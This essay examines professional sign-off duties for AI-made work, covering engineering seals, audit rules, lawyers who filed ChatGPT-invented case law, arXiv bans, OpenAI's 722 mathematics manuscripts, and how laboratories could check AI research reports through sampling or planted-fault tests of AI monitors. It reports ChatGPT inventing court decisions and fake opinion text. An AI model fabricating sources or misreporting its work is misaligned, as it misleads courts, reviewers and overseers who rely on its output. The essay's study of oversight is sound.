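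In a separate position statement, NSPE argues that those who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the standards of engineering licensure. This would be a large change, because many American software developers now work under industrial exemptions. The engineer who seals the drawings could share responsibility with the people who made the software, but she would still have to check the drawings.

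### AI in audits

Audit regulators have also left responsibility with the people who sign. In July 2024 the PCAOB's staff published a summary of their discussions with audit firms about generative AI. The firms were using it mainly for administrative work and research, such as drafting memos and searching their own guidance. They told the staff that whoever used a tool remained responsible for the result, and that supervisors had to review the work as they would have without the tool.

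The PCAOB had changed its evidence rules a month earlier to cover software that analyses electronic data. The changes apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so the toolmaker's 2026 audit would be its first under them. Among other things, auditors must evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outsiders and gave to the auditors. Like North Carolina's engineering board, the PCAOB is concerned with the inputs to an analysis as well as its results.

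Software could let the toolmaker's auditors examine all 9,000 invoices instead of 120. That would remove the risk of an unlucky sample, but not the risk of failing to recognise a forgery. If a program accepts one forged delivery note, it will probably accept others made the same way, whereas one trainee might catch a forgery that another missed. The partner would need to know how often the program misses forgeries that the team plants to test it.

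The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, published guidance on AI in June 2025, with a worked example and advice on documentation. It also reviewed how the six largest firms approve automated tools, including those that use AI, and found that the firms generally did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. A firm that counts how many teams use a tool, but not how many errors it catches or misses, cannot tell whether its audits are improving.

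The PCAOB's inspection reports do not fill this gap, because they describe a deficiency by the account affected and the auditing standard breached. If a partner relied on a faulty AI summary, the finding might appear only as too little evidence about revenue. Inspectors could record whether software did the deficient work, which would allow a comparison of audits done with and without AI.

### Invented cases in signed court filings

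American lawyers have a longer public record of signing AI-made work. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, that her legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Her certificate is limited to what she knows, as an officer's is, but the rule also requires her to inquire.

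In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Steven Schwartz, the lawyer for a passenger suing an airline, used ChatGPT for research, and it invented court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing, but did not read the cases it cited. When the court asked for copies, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also made up. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two men and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the false opinions. He did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools, but held that they must make sure their filings are accurate.

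The case received worldwide publicity, but lawyers have continued to file invented citations. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It had about 120 entries in May 2025, more than 500 by that November and more than 1,000 by the spring of 2026.

Courts have commonly fined American lawyers a few thousand dollars, sometimes also ordering them to take training or pay the other side's costs, or referring them to a disciplinary body. Some judges think fines are too weak. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. One had added citations from ChatGPT to a colleague's draft, and nobody had checked them.

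Charlotin's count can't be used as a failure rate. It covers many countries, and people representing themselves account for a large share of the entries. It leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them. American courts receive millions of filings a year, and no one knows how many were drafted with AI. Part of the count's growth may also come from judges and opponents looking harder for invented citations.

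Still, the entries involving lawyers show that people do not reliably check work even when they must sign it, have a duty of inquiry and risk public embarrassment. Looking up a case takes a minute or two, and the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to do it. An AI system's misdescription of a real case is harder to catch, because someone has to read the case.

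## How each duty would apply to automated research

Lawyers who file invented citations answer to a judge, while researchers have usually answered only to journal editors and their employers. In 2026, however, several publishing venues set specific penalties for careless use of AI.

Journals already treat authorship as a kind of sign-off. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires every author to accept accountability for all aspects of the work. It does not allow chatbots as authors because they cannot be accountable. arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, has a similar rule. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, wrote in a post quoted by FlowingData (2026) that authors who put their names on a paper take full responsibility for its contents,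 "irrespective of how the contents were generated". arXiv bans authors for a year if their paper contains incontrovertible evidence that they did not check a language model's output.

Such evidence includes references to papers that do not exist and leftover notes from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment (CERN Courier, 2026). After the year ends, arXiv may still require an author's papers to pass peer review elsewhere first, typically until they have submitted three.

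The ban punishes authors for not checking, whether or not the paper is right. Someone who works honestly through a proof and misses an error risks no penalty, while someone whose correct paper cites an invented article could be banned for a year. The evidence is easy to find, as Borgers's false claims were easy to disprove, because nobody has to judge the substance of the work. But the rule catches only visible carelessness. An author can run the references through another program, delete the stray notes and post an analysis he has never read. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

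arXiv normally holds all co-authors jointly responsible, provided that they agreed to be listed. It would not suspend thousands of physicists because one member of their collaboration posted a bad paper. Instead it would leave the collaboration to identify and punish that person, although it might suspend him as well.

Conferences also impose penalties. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, says it requires authors to disclose their use of language models, holds them responsible for the output and rejects papers whose authors hid extensive use. ICML, another large conference, reports in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that it rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 referees who had also submitted papers broke rules on AI use that they had explicitly accepted. The organisers could count only the breaches they detected. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*,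 they can reject every paper on which an offending referee is an author, whatever its merit, so a co-author who obeyed the rules could lose a good paper.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased AI model. In August it had shared only ten results, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The new manuscripts covered 372 families of related results, which OpenAI selected after giving the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Nearly all of the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

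About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts have a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, roughly 216 main results have no such proof. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not finished papers. It concedes that some of the unformalised results could contain errors and has promised quick corrections.

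OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer. The group has not endorsed the findings. Its members accept no payment and have no power over any company's decisions, and AGMAI states that companies are responsible for those decisions. OpenAI is therefore the only party vouching for the unformalised results. It does not claim that they are all correct, but it has promised to correct any errors.

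OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers, and OpenAI revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. The true share of faulty manuscripts is probably higher, because checking research-level proofs takes months and few mathematicians had read any of the manuscripts.

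Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable. He also expects errors, some possibly serious, and worries most about the proofs that have not been checked in Lean. Melissa Lee of Monash University reported that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on a favourite problem. Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the start of a new era. These views are compatible, since a proof can be correct and important even if no human can yet follow it. A signer required to understand what she signed could not sign such a proof, however likely it was to be right.

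Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, readers could not estimate how many of the model's apparent successes are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model correctly solves 340 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but false proof for 1% of the rest. It would produce about 37 false results, so nearly one in ten of its apparent successes would be wrong.

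### Publishing what nobody understands

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, describes the profession's usual standard, which is that authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. They also give seminars and answer colleagues' questions, which comes close to the California test for engineers. AGMAI recommends keeping this standard for any AI-made result that a responsible mathematician fully understands.

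It recommends different rules for papers "not yet understood by anybody". The laboratory should search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, have a model rewrite the proof in a normal mathematical style, and formalise it as far as possible. The laboratory should also publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning and the computing cost, and say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve. It should then help pay for people to understand the work, with independent non-profit bodies deciding who gets the money.

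These rules replace a signer who claims to understand the result now with a file that others can examine and a company's promise to pay for understanding it later. This resembles the auditor's documentation standard more than an engineer's seal. OpenAI met some of the recommendations by publishing the number of problems attempted and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. It did not publish the prompts, according to International Business Times.

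AGMAI was trying to improve the practice but does not endorse it, and it asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on private models. After the release, the Association for Human Mathematics went further, calling the publication of over 700 files at once "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI (AHM, 2026).

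A Lean proof makes signing much easier but does not remove the need for it. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* makes this point about its 68 problems. AI wrote 18 of the formal statements, and Epoch warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that there may be errors. Reading a statement and its definitions may take an hour, whereas following the proof could take months. A mathematician could truthfully sign that the theorem is correctly stated and that the computer accepted the proof, without claiming to know why the theorem is true.

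### Two rejected papers

Most AI research cannot be checked this way, because its conclusions rest on experiments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) obtained the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was designed for. The researchers gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. Authors from the original teams then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

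They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic data and dropped them when the tests failed. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried several ways of detecting the change in data, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that there was no useful signal to find. Its reviewer called this argument a "'proof by example' fallacy".

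The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. The main AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and it listed many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviewer had mentioned the worst faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

A rerun of one question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. The evidence covers only two questions. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions by their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Since neither grade was close to acceptance, bias probably did not decide the outcome. The result may not hold for newer models, which the team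 plans to test.

The experts could recognise the bad papers because they had spent months on the same questions. Most signers at a laboratory will be less prepared, and will often see a paper after several rounds of caveats have been added.

### What laboratories sign

A mistaken theorem does little immediate damage, but laboratories also use AI-assisted research to decide whether a model is safe to release. Named people already approve some of these decisions. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gave the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group.

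These policies specify who decides, but the companies wrote them and can change them. No regulator can bar the Responsible Scaling Officer from the profession for approving a model without reading the evidence. Since January 2026, large AI developers in California have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation for materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The duty falls on the company, and no individual has to sign.

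On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. It is two pages long and creates no legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to have:

1. internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended;
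2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and sees that problems are fixed.

A public company's accounts pass through nearly the same four layers, ending with the audit firm and the audit committee. The accord has no officer's certificate and no regulator. Dario Amodei and the other executives signed a promise to set up controls, whereas Tim Cook certified that Apple's controls existed and that he had evaluated them.

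The accord also does not define what qualifies an outside auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could help design a laboratory's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but her criticism is sound, because audit rules took decades to close the same gaps. Kumari reports in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

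Anthropic's planned stock-market listing would create a stronger duty than the accord, because investors could sue its officers and directors if the prospectus's claim that the company has met its AI research threshold were materially wrong. That prospectus is probably the closest thing so far to a legally enforceable sign-off on automated research.

### Taking part in the work

The engineer's duty would be the hardest to apply to automated research. Under NSPE's reading of responsible charge, the person who signs must direct the work from conception to completion. Someone who typed one prompt and received a finished proof had no part in the decisions in between. *Bird* would not help her, because the model holds no licence. She could qualify as a successor engineer does, by redoing the work, or pass California's questioning by studying the proof until she could explain each step. Either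 would take her far longer than the model took to produce the proof.

For experimental research, taking part is more practical and more useful. In Kirgis and colleagues' first experiment, a supervisor who checked the work after five hours could have asked why the agent had dropped two of its three planned methods without testing them. By the sixth day, she could only reject the paper or start again.

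The number of signers a laboratory needs depends on how many reports it produces. In a hypothetical laboratory, AI systems produce 200 research reports a week, and a competent person needs six hours to read one closely. Reading them all takes 1,200 hours, or 40 signers who each read for 30 hours a week. If signers also spend three one-hour sessions on each report while the work is under way, the total rises to 1,800 hours and 60 signers. A laboratory with thousands of staff could spare 60 people, but it would lose much of the labour it had hoped to save.

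### Sampling the reports

An auditor would read a sample. If the laboratory's signers drew 59 reports at random and found no faults, they could state with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of a large stream of reports are faulty. The arithmetic is the same as for the toolmaker's invoices (0.95 to the power of 59 is slightly under 5%). Reading the 59 reports would take 354 hours, or a week's work for 12 people. Three people could do it in four weeks, provided that nobody changed the AI systems in the meantime.

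If the signers find one faulty report among the 59, they would need a sample of 93 with no more than one faulty report to make the same statement. Checking 93 reports takes 558 hours.

The statement also gives no assurance about any particular unread report. If eight of one week's 200 reports were faulty, a sample of 59 would miss all eight about 6% of the time. The signers would then have a clean sample and no way to tell which of the other 141 reports were faulty. A laboratory that uses a particular report to decide whether a model is safe needs to know whether that report is sound, so it should read the reports behind such decisions in full and sample the rest.

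Sampling also requires agreement on what a fault is. Auditors have accounting standards and engineers have building codes, but research has nothing comparable. Kirgis and colleagues report that when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A laboratory could narrow the definition to faults that competent readers would agree on, such as a number that the code does not reproduce or a conclusion that the data contradict. But it would then learn little about the poor judgment that made the two NeurIPS attempts fail.

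Readers also miss faults. If they caught only 70% of the faulty reports they read, and 5% of all reports were faulty, a sample of 59 would appear clean about 12% of the time.

### Certifying the controls

The laboratory's research director could instead sign for the system that checks the reports, as a certifying officer does. Suppose an AI monitor reads all 200. Each quarter her staff plant 59 faulty reports, which take four hours each to prepare, or about 18 hours a week in total. If the monitor flags all 59, she can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of faults like the ones they planted.

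| Approach | Hours a week | Signers needed | What a signer could truthfully state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take part in every report and read it | 1,800 | 60 | She knows the main decisions behind this report and agrees with them |
| Read every report | 1,200 | 40 | She has read this report and found no fault |
| Read a random 59 | 354 | 12 | Fewer than 5% of reports are faulty, with 95% confidence |
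| Test the monitor with planted faults | 18 | 1 | The monitor catches most faults of the kinds tested |

Testing the monitor takes the least work, but it supports the weakest claim about any single report. In a hypothetical case with 200 reports a week, if one in ten were faulty and the monitor missed 5% of those, one bad report would get through every week.

The director could ask team leaders for sub-certifications, but a leader whose agents wrote 20 reports would face the same problem with fewer reports. The planted faults may also be too easy to catch, because staff can only plant mistakes they have thought of.

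A more serious problem is that AI systems can share faults. If the models that write and check the reports came from the same laboratory, they may have learned the same mistaken assumption, and the monitor would approve it every time. Even models from different companies learn from much of the same text. People who checked a random sample of reports could still estimate how common such a fault was, if they could recognise it. A useful check would draw on evidence from outside the system, such as a Lean proof, a rerun of the experiment on new data or the judgement of a reader who did not consult the model. A bank confirmation could have exposed HealthSouth's missing cash in the same way.

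### Who employs the signer

Everyone in the hypothetical laboratory works for a company that wants correct reports soon. Company engineers and certifying officers are in the same position, but an outside auditor gives an opinion alongside the officer's certificate, and an engineer can lose a licence that she needs for her next job. A laboratory employee who signed carelessly might lose her job, but the people who wanted her signature would make that decision, and no licensing board could stop a rival from hiring her to do the same work. arXiv's ban is closer to a professional sanction, but it does not affect internal reports that nobody posts.

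AGMAI shows how hard it is to combine independence with power. OpenAI had approached some of the mathematicians about forming an external advisory board, and they decided, with its agreement, to create their own group instead. This kept them independent, but OpenAI could publish without their approval. The laboratory's research director could stop a publication, but she is not independent. Sarbanes-Oxley addressed this problem for auditors by requiring companies to file an outside firm's opinion and by giving a public body the power to punish the firm. The accord neither requires such an opinion from its outside evaluators nor puts them under such a body.

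### The moral crumple zone

A sign-off may also do harm if the signer takes the blame for something she could not control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. She argued that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its owner. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which the operators' mistakes got more attention than the automation that had confused them.

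A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits her description in part. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, because she had been streaming a television programme on her phone, but federal investigators also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for disabling the car's own emergency braking while the computer drove.

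The hypothetical laboratory could easily create such a position. If it gave one employee all 200 reports and her usual 30 hours, she would have nine minutes for each, and her signature would identify someone to blame without making the reports any safer.

One reply is that the fault lies in the terms of the job, which can be changed. Under the national model rules, an engineer may seal another person's work only if she had the authority to change it. A laboratory could likewise let signers stop a release, limit how many reports each may sign, and publish the number. This reply is convincing if signers can refuse, but less so if they would lose their jobs for refusing, as Carl Bass lost his post at Andersen because of his objections.

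Another reply is to make the firm liable. The firm decides how many signers to hire and which monitors to run, so it could have prevented the failure it is penalized for. US audit firms already sign opinions in their own names and pay nearly all of the PCAOB's fines. But the individual responsible for a failure would pay little or none of the firm's fine. Duncan had strong personal reasons to keep Enron as a client even if doing so harmed Andersen. If only the firm were liable for a report, an employee with doubts would have less reason to risk an argument with her manager.

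The two forms of liability can be combined, with the individual liable only for what she controlled. A signer would answer for claims about her own conduct, such as having read the report and rerun its main experiment, and the company would answer for the result. Its senior officers could also lose part of their pay if a serious failure came to light, as they can under section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley. This would shift some of the liability from the signer to the people who set her workload.

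### Licensing AI developers

If AI developers were held to licensing standards, as NSPE urges, the signer would be a licensed professional. NSPE also wants other technical staff held to the same ethical standards. Upgrades would need the same care as the first launch, which matters for software that companies change every few weeks. In an earlier submission to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, NSPE proposed giving a credentialed person the authority to approve or reject an AI project's process and methods. That proposal answers part of Elish's objection, because the person who took responsibility would also have the power to refuse.

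NSPE's members would gain from a rule that required more licensed engineers. Its proposal also revives an old dispute about software. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers because it thought licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. NCEES introduced a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013 and dropped it after 2019, because only 81 people had taken it in five sittings. The industrial exemptions meant that few developers needed a licence.

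Those critics were writing about ordinary software, but their main argument applies even more strongly to AI research. A licensing exam tests whether a candidate knows methods that the profession has agreed on, such as how to size a beam in engineering. Nobody has agreed on how to show that a new AI system is safe, and an exam written in 2026 would probably be out of date before the first candidates qualified.

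NSPE could reply that an exam is only part of a licence. A board can also take a licence away, and that threat gives an engineer a reason to refuse an employer's request. The power to take a licence away does not depend on a settled body of knowledge. The PCAOB can bar an auditor for falsifying a file without deciding whether the client's accounts were right, and a public body could bar a laboratory signer who claimed to have read reports she never opened.
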